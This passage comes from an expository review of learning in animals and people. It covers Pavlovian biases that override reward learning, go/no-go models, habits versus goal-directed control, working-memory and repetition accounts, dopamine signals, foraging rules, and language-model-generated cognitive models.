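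The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is harder to assess. Marblestone compares the newborn cortex to a neural network with random starting connections, although he adds that its existing structure contributes something to what it can do. People who think the cortex contains more inborn knowledge can point out that regions made of the same cell types may still be wired differently. The cell atlases therefore cannot show that the cortex starts without useful content.

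HVC and LMAN belong to the songbird's equivalent of the cortex, and Area X belongs to its basal ganglia, so the theory would place all three in the learning system. Yet they form a specialised song circuit, with different roles in timing, variation and learning. The bird does not have to discover that it should vary its song, or which part of its brain should receive the resulting error. Its learning system may contain no notes at first, but it is well prepared to learn them.

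The theory's defenders can accept this. According to the preprint, the genome specifies the learning algorithms and adjusts their settings for different kinds of information, while experience supplies the content. But these settings can greatly reduce how much an animal must learn, so the difference between a specialised learner and one with inborn knowledge is partly a matter of degree. To settle the remaining dispute, researchers would have to show what a region of cortex can recognise or control before the animal has had any relevant experience.

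## When do inborn responses override learned reward?

The inborn machinery described so far mostly helps animals learn, by giving them goals, standards and training signals. But inborn responses can also interfere with learning. An animal may keep making a response that makes it lose food, even after many chances to learn a better one.

### Two failures of training

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks in a narrow runway that contained a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, a machine moved the cup in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so they had a longer walk to the food. For the others, it moved twice as far, so they had to walk away from the food to reach it. A 5 cm step towards the cup widened the gap by 5 cm, and a 5 cm step away narrowed it by the same amount.

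Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. Chicks with the slower cup reached it on 94% of trials if their visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 99% if only the cup moved. The figures for the faster cup were 22% and 35%. When Hershberger switched the machine off at the end, every group reached the food at least 96% of the time.

Some of the chicks with the faster cup learned to reach it but then got worse. For these chicks, only the cup moved, so they could walk towards a piece of glittery tape on the wall that marked where they would meet it. They became good at this, but then began turning towards the cup too early, which drove it away. By the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved.

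Keller and Marian Breland trained thousands of animals for shows and advertisements, and saw a similar decline. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that had to put two coins in a metal box to earn food. It spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box, much as raccoons handle crayfish. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and at first did so quickly, but after weeks or months they began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough to eat, and making it hungrier did not help.

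The Brelands called this "instinctive drift" because the animals drifted from what they had learned towards the way their species normally handles food. Their evidence consists of trainers' reports, without control groups, and not every animal drifted. Most of the chickens learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but about 20% dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor. The problem with the coins, however, appeared in one pig after another.

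### Why a reward learner should have adapted

An animal that chose actions only for the reward they bring should have solved both problems. Approaching the faster cup brought no food, so the value of approaching should have stayed low, while every successful retreat should have raised the value of retreating. A learner would have to try retreating to discover this, but Hershberger's chicks reached the food on a fair number of trials, and some had already found a method that worked.

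The pigs had also learned the right action before they drifted into rooting, which only delayed their food. With a discount γ of 0.9 per second, ten seconds of rooting would reduce the value of the food from 1 to about 0.35. The coin itself had presumably become a secondary reward, but the pigs would have got the food it predicted soonest by letting go of it.

In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never approached or pecked at food. When a light on a key signalled food, the chicks approached it and made feeding movements at it, even though doing so cancelled the food. These movements had therefore never earned them food. The chicks did not respond this way when the light signalled sand, so lights in general did not attract them. These results make it difficult to defend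 the pure reward learner by supposing that pecking is a primary reward for chickens, as rooting might be for pigs. One would have to say that pecking at a thing becomes rewarding once that thing predicts food, which is close to redescribing a Pavlovian response.

### Pavlovian and instrumental control in competition

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) gives a mathematical account of such failures. Its simplest case is a 1969 experiment on pigeons. Pigeons will peck a key that lights up before food arrives, even when the food comes whether or not they peck. In this experiment, pecking the lit key cancelled the food for that trial. The pigeons pecked less than usual but did not stop, so they lost food they could have had by not pecking.

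In the model, the pigeon learns the value of pecking, q(peck), and of holding back, q(hold). It also learns v, the average reward it gets when the key lights up. Its choice depends on two weights:

weight(hold) = (1 − ω)[q(hold) − v]

weight(peck) = (1 − ω)[q(peck) − v] + ωv

The number ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much influence Pavlovian control has. The terms in brackets represent instrumental control, which favours whichever action has brought more food. The last term, ωv, is the Pavlovian response. The more food the pigeon expects, the more this term inclines it to peck, regardless of what pecking has led to.

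Once the pigeon has learned the task, q(hold) is 1 and q(peck) is 0. The pigeon usually picks the action with the higher weight. With the setting Dayan and colleagues use for how consistently it does so, a pigeon with no Pavlovian control (ω = 0) holds back on 99% of trials. That falls to about 95% when ω is 0.2 and about 38% when ω is 0.8. At ω = 0.8, the pigeon's success keeps it from doing better, because holding back more often earns it more food, which makes it expect more and strengthens the urge to peck.

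In this account, both kinds of control can value the same food, but they differ in the actions they can use to get it. Pavlovian control has little more than approach and withdrawal. Dayan and colleagues cite Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs with food on the far side of a fence. Dogs released some distance from the fence ran around it, but dogs released close to it ran straight at the food and failed to reach it.

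People can also fail to resist something near at hand, such as a cream bun during a diet, and Dayan and colleagues suggest that Pavlovian approach is partly responsible. Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues tested this idea with 184 people in *Pavlovian impatience* (2024). They first found how much money today each person valued as highly as €28 in 120 days. Participants then had to learn when to press a key and when not to press it to win one of these sums. The prospect of the immediate sum made them more inclined to press, even though they valued the two sums equally.

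The model shows that competition can produce this kind of behaviour, but it does not predict which response an animal will make, because the modeller has to specify that pigeons peck. It also does not explain why the Brelands' animals got worse over weeks. Dayan and colleagues suggest that Pavlovian responses interfere more as an action becomes a habit, but they had not tested this idea.

Hershberger instead thought that a chick selects something it wants to see loom larger, and that its legs then automatically make the movements that normally produce that sight. One chick got around the problem by facing the side wall with its head up, stepping sideways until the tape was in front of it, and then lowering its head to eat. It succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the others. This fits Hershberger's explanation,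 since the chick did well only while it ignored the cup. It also fits the Pavlovian account, because a chick that does not look at the cup avoids the stimulus that triggers approach.

### The go/no-go task

Researchers usually study this competition in people with a task that separates what a person should do from what is at stake. The person sees one of four abstract pictures, then either presses a button ("go") or does nothing ("no-go"). They must learn the right response to each picture by trial and error, and the feedback is misleading on about a fifth of trials.

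| Condition | Right response | Usual result if right | Usual result if wrong | Effect of Pavlovian control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Press | Win points | Nothing | Helps |
| Go to avoid losing | Press | Nothing | Lose points | Hinders |
| No-go to win | Do nothing | Win points | Nothing | Hinders |
| No-go to avoid losing | Do nothing | Nothing | Lose points | Helps |

A pure reward learner should find it as easy to learn to press for a win as to learn to press to avoid a loss. People do not. The standard model of their choices adds two terms to the learned value of going:

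weight(go) = Q(go) + b + πV(cue)

weight(no-go) = Q(no-go)

Q(go) and Q(no-go) are the values the person has learned for each response to that picture, and b is a general preference for pressing. V(cue) is the average outcome the person expects from the picture, positive if it usually leads to wins and negative if it usually leads to losses. The parameter π (not the number 3.14) is the strength of the Pavlovian bias.

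Suppose a person is learning a "go to avoid losing" picture and has lost points about half the time, so V is −0.5. They have begun to learn that pressing is better, with Q(go) at −0.3 and Q(no-go) at −0.5. If b is 0 and π is 0.6, then

weight(go) = −0.3 + 0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.6

This is lower than −0.5, so the person tends to stay still even though they have learned that acting is better. The model turns the difference between the weights into a probability. At a typical inverse temperature of 5, the person would press 73% of the time without the bias and 38% with it.

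The bias should fade in this condition as the person improves, because fewer losses bring V closer to zero. In "no-go to win", the bias grows instead, because every success raises V and strengthens the urge to press, just as the pigeon's success strengthened its urge to peck.

Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, tested whether slower feedback would weaken the bias toward acting to win and staying still to avoid a loss. Learning from delayed feedback seems to rely less on the striatum, where many researchers think the bias arises, and more on conscious memory. They gave 28 people feedback half a second after the task confirmed their choice, and another 28 people feedback after 6.5 seconds. Across both groups, the odds of a correct response were about six times as high for pressing to win as for pressing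 to avoid a loss, and about three times as high for staying still to avoid a loss as for staying still to win. Each group showed a clear bias, and the difference between them was not significant, but the estimate of that difference was too imprecise to show that timing has no effect.

Practice does not easily remove Pavlovian bias. In *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space* (2021), Ereira, Pujol and colleagues ran five experiments in which people trained for three days. In the first, 42 people learned to overcome their general preference for pressing a button, but their Pavlovian bias remained. It disappeared in only one experiment, in which 26 people played a game about herding sheep and chose between the words "chase" and "ignore". Both answers required a button press, so their initial bias could not have been just a tendency to move or keep still. Several other features of the game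 also seem to have been necessary for removing the bias, because it remained when the researchers changed them. Losing the bias did not improve the players' overall accuracy, because they got better in the conditions where it had hindered them but worse in those where it had helped.

### Is the bias in responding or in learning?

In the standard model, a person learns the right values, but an inborn response bias pushes their choices away from those values. The same mistakes could arise if an inborn bias in the learning rule made the person learn the wrong values. They might learn more from a win after pressing than from other outcomes, and less from a loss after doing nothing. For example, a person whose normal learning rate is 0.3 might use 0.4 for a rewarded press and 0.2 for a punished failure to press. They would then be slow to learn that doing nothing was causing their losses.

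Vahedi and colleagues compared models with a response bias, a learning bias or both. The model with only a response bias fitted best overall, although a learning bias fitted some individuals better. People were more likely to repeat a response after a win if they had pressed, as a learning bias predicts. But after a loss they were more likely to change their response if they had done nothing, which is the opposite of what a learning bias predicts. Brain recordings did not show the stronger reaction to feedback after pressing that the researchers had expected from a learning bias.

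Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*. Their best model of people's normal behaviour included both biases and a third, a tendency to repeat any response more often when the picture offered a chance to win. They then tested whether they could change the biases separately. Before the task, 29 people received either 80 seconds of pulsed ultrasound aimed at one of two regions deep in the cortex or a sham treatment that only imitated the sound. Each person had all three treatments in different sessions.

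Stimulating the anterior insula with ultrasound weakened the learning bias (standardised effect −0.79), and stimulating the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex strengthened the tendency to repeat responses (0.73). Neither treatment significantly changed the response bias, although the researchers had predicted a change. Ultrasound could hardly weaken a learning bias that did not exist, so the weakening is stronger evidence for that bias than a comparison of models alone. However, the study was small, and the estimated size of each bias depends on the model used.

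Both studies therefore support a response bias but disagree about whether a learning bias also exists. An earlier study by de Boer and colleagues, which Vahedi and colleagues cite, attributed the whole effect to learning. That seems unlikely, because people also show the bias when they learn by watching someone else, with no rewarded presses of their own to learn from. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Vahedi and colleagues had 160 trials from each person, while Koutsoumpari and colleagues had 320 in every session. More trials make it easier to detect a second, subtler bias.

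### Dopamine and immediate behaviour

A leading explanation of the bias is that dopamine both carries the prediction error and immediately makes an animal more vigorous, especially in approaching things. A signal that something good is coming would then encourage action even when the right response is to wait.

Drug studies in people support dopamine's roles in reward learning and vigour, but not its link with Pavlovian bias. In *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) combined 68 studies of dopamine drugs and 39 of serotonin drugs in healthy volunteers. Raising dopamine slightly improved learning from reward (a standardised effect of 0.26) and made people respond more vigorously for it (0.32), but had no clear effect on Pavlovian biases. Raising serotonin strengthened the tendency to hold back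 when a loss threatened (0.36), but only in the six studies that tested the same people with and without the drug.

In fruit flies, activating the same dopamine neurons can teach attraction to an odour and cause immediate avoidance. Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, used light to activate a group of dopamine neurons that normally respond to sugar. When they did this while flies smelled an odour, the flies later sought out that odour, as if it had come with food. But when flies could choose between two identical sugar sources, they ate much less from the one where feeding switched the neurons on, although the researchers had expected them to eat more. The flies also avoided areas where light activated the neurons, and ran faster and turned more, as flies do when something is unpleasant. They avoided these areas even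 when the odour they had learned to like was present.

A likely explanation is that the dopamine neurons affect the downstream cells that drive avoidance in two ways. Dopamine weakens the connections through which an odour excites these cells, so the fly avoids that odour less in future. But the dopamine neurons may also excite the cells directly, which makes the fly move away at once. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues inferred this from the known wiring and did not record from the cells.

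The finding has limits. Silencing the dopamine neurons also reduced feeding, so flies seem to need some activity in them to eat normally. Activating any of four smaller subsets taught flies to like an odour without driving them away, and activating a different subset somewhat increased feeding. Real food probably never activates the whole group as the light did. Another laboratory, using the same genetic method, found that flies preferred places where the neurons were active, and nobody has explained the difference. Even so, the experiments show that a signal can teach an animal to value something without making it approach that thing at that moment, so knowing what strengthens behaviour is not enough to predict what an animal will do.

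### A defect or a useful default?

Pavlovian responses can speed up learning. Dayan and colleagues note that pigeons start pecking a lit key reliably sooner if food follows the light whether or not they peck than if they have to peck to get it. The Pavlovian bias can also make pigeons lose food and people lose points, and researchers have linked it to gambling and drug use. But the experiments that reveal the bias are designed to make it fail. In one, food moves away from an approaching animal at twice the animal's speed, which rarely happens outside the laboratory.

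Inborn responses are easiest to justify when mistakes can kill. Suppose an animal that meets a predator can freeze or run, freezing is right in 95% of places, and the wrong choice is fatal half the time. An animal that picks at random has a 25% chance of dying at its first encounter, compared with 2.5% for one born to freeze. No learning rule can remove this difference, because the animal has no experience to learn from yet. Lloyd and Dayan point out that inborn responses are also useful for safer activities, such as handling food, mating and parenting, if the best way to do them has stayed the same over many generations.

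This explains why an animal would start with a default, but not why it would keep one that fails. A default could work like a set of starting values that guide an animal at first and give way to experience. Hershberger's chicks had a hundred trials to learn otherwise and the Brelands' pigs had months, and neither risked death by trying something else. Dayan and colleagues argue that ω should start high, since evolution has tested the inborn response over many generations, and should fall if the response keeps failing. The three-day training experiments suggest that ω seldom falls quickly in people.

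*Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025) cites studies that found a stronger bias after trauma and in a first episode of psychosis, but a weaker one in depression and schizophrenia. This mixed pattern does not favour the idea that the bias is simply a defect, because one might expect a defect to be stronger in people who are unwell. The findings are only correlations, however, and the task does not measure individual differences very reliably.

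The bias is better understood as a default that adjusts too little to unusual surroundings, perhaps because such surroundings were rare as pigs evolved. A pig's ancestors would seldom have lost food by rooting at something that predicted it, so those that could learn to stop would have had little advantage.

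## How many strategies do animals combine?

Models of Pavlovian bias usually treat what an animal has learned about its actions as a single set of values built up from reward. But a rat might press a lever for food because it has a stored value for pressing, because it expects the food and wants it, or because it is repeating what it did last time. The rat's behavior looks the same in each case while the food keeps coming, so researchers distinguish between them by changing something after the rat has learned.

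### Making the food unattractive

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then took the lever away and paired the food with illness. When the lever returned, moderately trained rats did not press it, but extensively trained rats still did.

This method is called outcome devaluation. The final test takes place without food, so the rats cannot learn anything new. A stored value contains no record of which food produced it, so it stays high until the rat presses again and gets the bad food. A rat that predicts which food it will get and then judges how much it wants that food can stop at once. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes after devaluation and habitual if it does not. Many researchers equate goal-directed action with model-based learning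 and habit with model-free learning.

Sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of training. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats that learned two actions for two different foods remained sensitive even after extensive training. Rats also seem to remain sensitive in the last step before eating, when they reach into the food tray, though fewer experiments have tested this.

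Brain damage can remove either kind of control and leave the other working. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, learn to press a lever fairly normally but never become insensitive to devaluation. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect, making even moderately trained rats insensitive. This is good evidence that rats have at least two ways of controlling the same action.

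The evidence for people is weaker. Tricomi and colleagues reported that extra training made people's responses more habitual, but several later attempts failed to reproduce this. *The evaluation of devaluation* reports another failure, in an experiment that used money because researchers can't compel volunteers to eat. It suggests that the apparent habits in these experiments came from inadequate devaluation, since a volunteer who still likes a snack a little has a reason to keep pressing for it.

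### A plan or a stored value?

Daw, Niv and Dayan also proposed an explanation for why an animal would have both kinds of control, and how it might choose between them. In their model, a planning system and a stored-value system each estimate the probability that an action will lead to reward. Each also keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is. The animal uses the estimate with the lower variance:

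Q(s, a) = Q_plan(s, a) if Var_plan < Var_stored, and Q_stored(s, a) otherwise

Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds. An animal that knows a lever gives a reward exactly half the time has no uncertainty in this sense, even though it can't predict the result of the next press.

Planning makes better use of limited experience than stored values do. When a rat learns something new about the food, planning can immediately apply this to every action that leads to it, whereas stored values change one step at a time, working back from the food, as in the example of the seed and the bush. But each step of a plan adds some error, because working through the possibilities is difficult, while reading off a stored value adds almost none. Neither system's estimates ever become completely certain, because the world may change and make old experience less relevant.

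Suppose that after ten rewards the variance is 0.02 for the plan and 0.03 for the stored value, so the rat plans. After a hundred rewards, they might be 0.012 and 0.008, so the rat switches to the stored value and ignores devaluation. The model therefore accounts for the effect of training, and it also accounts for both exceptions. Reaching into the food tray requires a shorter plan than pressing the lever, so planning keeps its advantage there. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which also favours planning.

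In studies of incentive learning, thirsty rats worked more for sugar water only if they had drunk it while thirsty before. This experience is usually thought to teach them what sugar water is worth. Daw and colleagues suggest that it instead made the estimate from planning more certain, so that planning took control. If so, rats without a working stored-value system should not need the experience, and testing such rats could distinguish the two interpretations.

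The model reproduces the general pattern of results but not the exact sizes of the effects. There is limited evidence on how the brain might compare uncertainties. The infralimbic cortex is one candidate for making this comparison, because damage there makes extensively trained rats sensitive to devaluation again.

Arbitration might also depend on how much effort each method takes. Kool (2018) notes that planning is slower and more demanding, so an animal might accept a slightly worse estimate to save effort. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on planning when they had to hold other information in mind. This result is consistent with arbitration based on either effort or accuracy, because a distraction makes planning both more effortful and less accurate.

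### Habits as whole sequences

In Daw and colleagues' model, the two systems compete at every step. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that planning instead selects whole habits. A person might decide to eat at a restaurant across the road, which triggers a familiar sequence of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing. The person starts planning again only when the sequence ends, perhaps to choose from the menu. Habits don't adjust when outcomes change because the person doesn't evaluate each step in the sequence separately.

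Dezfouli and Balleine tested this with 15 people, who each completed 270 trials. On each trial, a person pressed one of two keys, which brought up one of two slot machines. Key 1 brought up the first machine 70% of the time and the second 30%, and key 2 did the reverse. The person then pressed one of the same two keys to play the machine, with either a 70% or a 20% chance of winning money. These chances changed from time to time.

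Suppose someone presses key 1, gets the second machine and wins. A planner would start the next trial with key 2, because it leads to the second machine more often. Someone who repeats whatever preceded a win would press key 1 again. People did some of each. Researchers had taken the repetition in such tasks as a sign of model-free values, but it could also occur if people had joined the two key presses into a sequence and repeated all of it.

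The second press can distinguish these explanations when the machine is different from the one on the previous trial. People who had stored the two presses as a sequence would tend to repeat the second press even on a different machine, whereas a stored value for the first press gives no reason to do so. After a win, people who repeated their first press also tended to repeat the second on a different machine, and they made these repeated presses faster than other second presses. When they switched their first press, they did not tend to repeat the second. A statistical comparison gave a 99% probability that the sequence models described the group better than the step-by-step models did.

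The experiment was small, and two key presses may be unusually easy to learn as a single sequence. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that people might learn model-free values for whole sequences, which this experiment could not detect. Reward also still influenced which sequences people repeated. The experiment weakens only the inference that a habit depends on a stored value for each separate action.

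### When people repeat their mistakes

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025), Anne Collins questions whether people use such stored values at all in a common kind of learning experiment. Collins analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each picture. They worked on two to six pictures at a time and saw each one 10 to 15 times. In six of the datasets, the feedback was always accurate.

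People learned almost perfectly after very few attempts when there were two or three pictures, but improved gradually when there were six. A standard reward learner stores a separate value for each combination of picture and key, so extra pictures should not slow it down in this way. The difference suggests that people also use working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a short time. Researchers, including Collins, had therefore modelled this task as a mixture of working memory and slower reward learning.

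Collins could test the slower part because the task had three keys, so each picture had two wrong ones. Whenever someone pressed a wrong key, Collins counted how often they had already pressed each of the two wrong keys for that picture. Someone who learns from failure should usually press the one they have pressed less often. People did so when there were few pictures, but this tendency disappeared with six pictures in four of the five datasets that included six-picture sets. In two datasets, it reversed late in learning with the larger sets, and people tended to press the wrong key they had already pressed more often. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because enough random pressing to produce this pattern would have made people much less accurate than they were.

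None of the models that combined working memory with reward learning reproduced the pattern. Even a version whose reward learner ignored errors predicted too much avoidance, because working memory still steered people away from their mistakes and nothing pulled them back. The model that fitted best had a slow process that strengthens whatever the person chose:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

H is the strength of the link between a picture and the key the person pressed. A reward learner would have r in place of the 1, so a correct press would raise the value and a mistake would lower it. In this model, a mistake also raises H, but H can rise by less because the model allows a smaller step size α after mistakes.

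Working memory, in contrast, stores the latest outcome in one step. It then fades back towards its starting value. The person's choices are a weighted mixture of the two processes:

P(key) = wP_memory(key) + (1 − w)P_slow(key)

The weight w falls when there are more pictures than working memory can hold. If a person can hold three pictures and w is 0.9 for three or fewer, w is 0.45 for six.

### How two poor learners make a good one

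Suppose key B is correct for the cat. All values start at one third, since one key in three is right, and α is 0.3 after both successes and mistakes. The person tries A, which is wrong. Working memory now stores 0 for A, so they try another key and happen to press B. This is correct, so working memory stores 1 for B and they press it again. The table shows what a slow process and a standard reward learner would each learn from these presses.

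| Press | Feedback | Slow process: A, B, C | Reward learner: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A | Wrong | 0.53, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.23, 0.33, 0.33 |
| B | Right | 0.53, 0.53, 0.33 | 0.23, 0.53, 0.33 |
| B | Right | 0.53, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.23, 0.67, 0.33 |
| B | Right | 0.53, 0.77, 0.33 | 0.23, 0.77, 0.33 |

On its own, the slow process would have failed after the first press. A had become the strongest key, so the process would have kept choosing A and strengthening it, without ever selecting the correct key.

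Working memory alone would also have done poorly. With six pictures, as many as ten other trials can come between two appearances of the cat. If the remembered value for B moves a fifth of the way back to one third on every trial, it falls from 1 to 0.55 after five trials and to 0.40 after ten, when it is only a weak guide.

The two processes work well together. Working memory gets the person to press B a few times, and the slow process makes B the strongest key because they have pressed it most. They therefore still usually press B when the memory fades. The slow process and the reward learner give B the same value throughout and differ only over the early mistake, A. If the person slips, the slow process favours A, which they have already tried, while the reward learner favours the untried C. Collins's count of repeated errors can detect this difference.

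Collins also simulated a choice between two options with different chances of reward. On its own, the slow process chose at random on average, whatever the chances were. When a working memory that kept only each option's last outcome guided half of the choices, the slow process developed preferences much like those of a reward learner.

### What Collins's result leaves open

Learning still depends on reward, because working memory uses the outcome of each press. Collins does not count working memory as a standard reward learner because it holds little and forgets quickly. But it follows the usual update rule with a learning rate of 1, so one could reasonably call it reinforcement learning with a short memory. That description fits even better in the seventh dataset, where the feedback was sometimes misleading and the working-memory part could combine outcomes from several trials. The slow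 process was again unaffected by whether a choice had succeeded, but this dataset included only 34 people.

These were also short laboratory tasks, in which people learned arbitrary pairings for money or course credit. A process that matters over months of foraging might contribute little in an hour of pressing keys. The data also don't rule out some reward learning in the slower part. A model that added a reward learner to working memory and the slow process also reproduced the pattern of errors, though the addition did not improve the fit.

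Other evidence suggests that people do learn values automatically. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, people assigned value to features of their actions that did not predict reward, despite clear instructions and extensive practice, and so earned less money. The tendency was stronger in people with less working memory. Deliberate memory, or a process that treats successes and failures alike, can't easily explain these results.

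### A dopamine signal for repetition

The term 1 − H in Collins's slow process is larger when the person's choice is less expected. It is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its past behaviour predicted that action. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a dopamine signal of this kind in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025).

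The mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to the left or right port for a reward. In the front of the striatum, dopamine followed the usual pattern of reward prediction errors. In the tail of the striatum, towards the back of the brain, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and barely responded to reward. This movement signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and was smaller when a mouse repeated the action it had last taken after the same sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the movement was the same. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal.

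Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the signal helps mice learn by using light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice made certain choices. The mice became more likely to make those choices over a session, but not on the first stimulated trials, so the dopamine was not simply driving the movement. Releasing it when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not seek out places where they received the stimulation. The signal apparently strengthened the link between a sound and an action without making anything rewarding.

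Mice without this dopamine supply learned more slowly and never became as accurate. In a computer model, a system that learned only from action prediction errors could not learn the task, because it kept choosing left and right at random. A reward learner could learn it, and the two together learned faster than the reward learner alone. This combination resembles Collins's, except that an ordinary reward learner replaces working memory. The mouse results therefore support the idea that one process learns by repetition, but not that stored reward values are unnecessary.

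The model also needed no separate mechanism to decide which system was in control. The reward learner's influence on actions faded once rewards became predictable, and the repetition system took over. Similarly, disabling cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training and a growing effect once the mice chose correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

The broader function of this part of the brain is less clear. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in their mice too. Different groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

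Experiments on the frontal cortex also separate repetition from reward seeking. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, only models that included both tendencies could capture how mice chose between options whose chances of reward switched. Silencing one frontal area while the mice were choosing made their choices more random, and silencing another just after a reward slowed their learning.

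### Models written by AI

All these conclusions depend on which models the researchers thought to compare. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, had a language model write the candidates. It repeatedly edited short computer programs that predicted an individual's next choice from its past choices and rewards. The first stage kept the programs that predicted best, and the second simplified them while keeping their accuracy above a set level.

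The researchers applied the method to five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies. The most accurate programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks did, and better than the best models experts had written by hand. These programs were long and hard to follow, but most of the simpler ones also beat the experts' models. In total, 54 of the 58 programs beat them significantly.

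The human data came from a task in which people repeatedly chose among four keys that gave between 1 and 100 points. When the researchers automatically removed parts of the programs, they found that the latest reward could replace the chosen key's old value, although the programs had first seemed to update it gradually. If a key gave 60 points and then 40, its value became 40, whereas gradual updating would produce a value in between. This resembles working memory as Collins describes it. The values of the keys they didn't choose drifted towards the recent average reward.

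These rules imply that a high reward on the last trial should make people repeat their choice, but high rewards on earlier trials should make them switch. The earlier rewards no longer affect the chosen key, whose value has been replaced, but they have raised the values of the alternatives. A standard reward learner does not imply this pattern, which the researchers found in the data.

Some of the programs also included a tendency to repeat a key, which vanished after a single different choice. People were more likely to go back to a key after a longer run of pressing it, up to runs of about five presses. Beyond that, longer runs made them less likely to return, whereas the experts' model predicted that the likelihood would keep rising.

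Programs for the other animals were different. In rats choosing between two ports, several learning processes influenced one another. Flies learned from prediction errors, but at a rate that varied with their recent experience. Programs for a two-stage rat task included both planned and model-free values, but removing the model-free ones usually made little difference. For monkeys, most programs separated an interest in new pictures from the value of the rewards those pictures brought, so an innate interest in novelty could influence choices directly, without first becoming reward. In the worm-foraging simulations, the novelty bonus was instead part of the reward signal.

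The tasks varied across humans, monkeys, rats and flies, so these differences may come from the tasks rather than the species. A program can also predict choices well without matching how the brain makes them, and Kasenberg and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses to test. Still, the search did not produce standard reward learning for every dataset, though it could have.

### Knowing when to leave

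Most of these experiments offer a choice between options available at the same time. A foraging animal more often has to decide whether to stay where it is. Suppose a person picks 10 berries from a bush in the first minute, 8 in the second and 6 in the third, and expects 4 in the fourth. If they gather 5 berries per minute on average, including the time spent walking between bushes, they should leave after the third minute. According to this rule, the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave when the next harvest would be smaller than the average harvest for the same amount of time.

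*Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015) tested how people learn such a threshold. In two experiments, people decided whether to keep harvesting a source that was running out or spend time moving to a fresh one. The researchers compared temporal-difference learning with a simpler rule, in which people keep a running average of past rewards and leave when the current source yields less than that average. The simpler rule better explained people's trial-by-trial decisions. It still learns from reward, but it tracks one average instead of separate values for staying and leaving in each situation.

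Real foragers do not follow the average exactly. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* reports that they often stay too long or leave too early, so its model gives each person a fixed threshold. When people repeated the task, this threshold was by far the most stable part of the model. A leaving rule may also work alongside planning. For example, drivers who know that airports and stadiums bring higher fares have to decide where to go next as well as when to leave (Zalabak, 2026).

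### How a model can credit the wrong process

A reward-learning model can fit behaviour that comes from something else, because its parameters can adjust to match that behaviour. If people remember the last outcome perfectly, the model can fit their choices with a very high learning rate. If they tend to repeat choices whether or not they win, the fitted learning rate may be higher for wins than for losses, because staying after a win looks like learning from it and staying after a loss looks like ignoring it. A researcher who fits only this kind of model would report two learning rates and miss the tendency to repeat.

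The mistake matters when researchers compare groups of people. Suppose patients have weaker working memory than healthy volunteers but learn equally well from reward in other ways. Fitting a model that leaves out working memory would probably produce a lower learning rate for the patients, and the researchers might then look for a fault in the patients' dopamine system.

Dezfouli and Balleine point out that the opposite mistake is also possible, since a person can seem to plan in the slot-machine task without doing so. If key 1 is better for a long time, a model-free learner usually presses it. Most of its wins then come when key 1 leads to its usual machine, and most of the wins that come when a key leads to its unusual machine follow a press of key 2. Because the learner usually returns to key 1, it tends to repeat its choice after the first kind of win and switch after the second, as a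 planner would.

More data from the same task may not distinguish two processes, since they can lead to identical predictions however many trials there are. Collins, for instance, could compare repeated mistakes with new ones because the task had three keys. With only two, a person would have had just one wrong key to press.

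## Are animals best described as reward learners with a few built-in goals?

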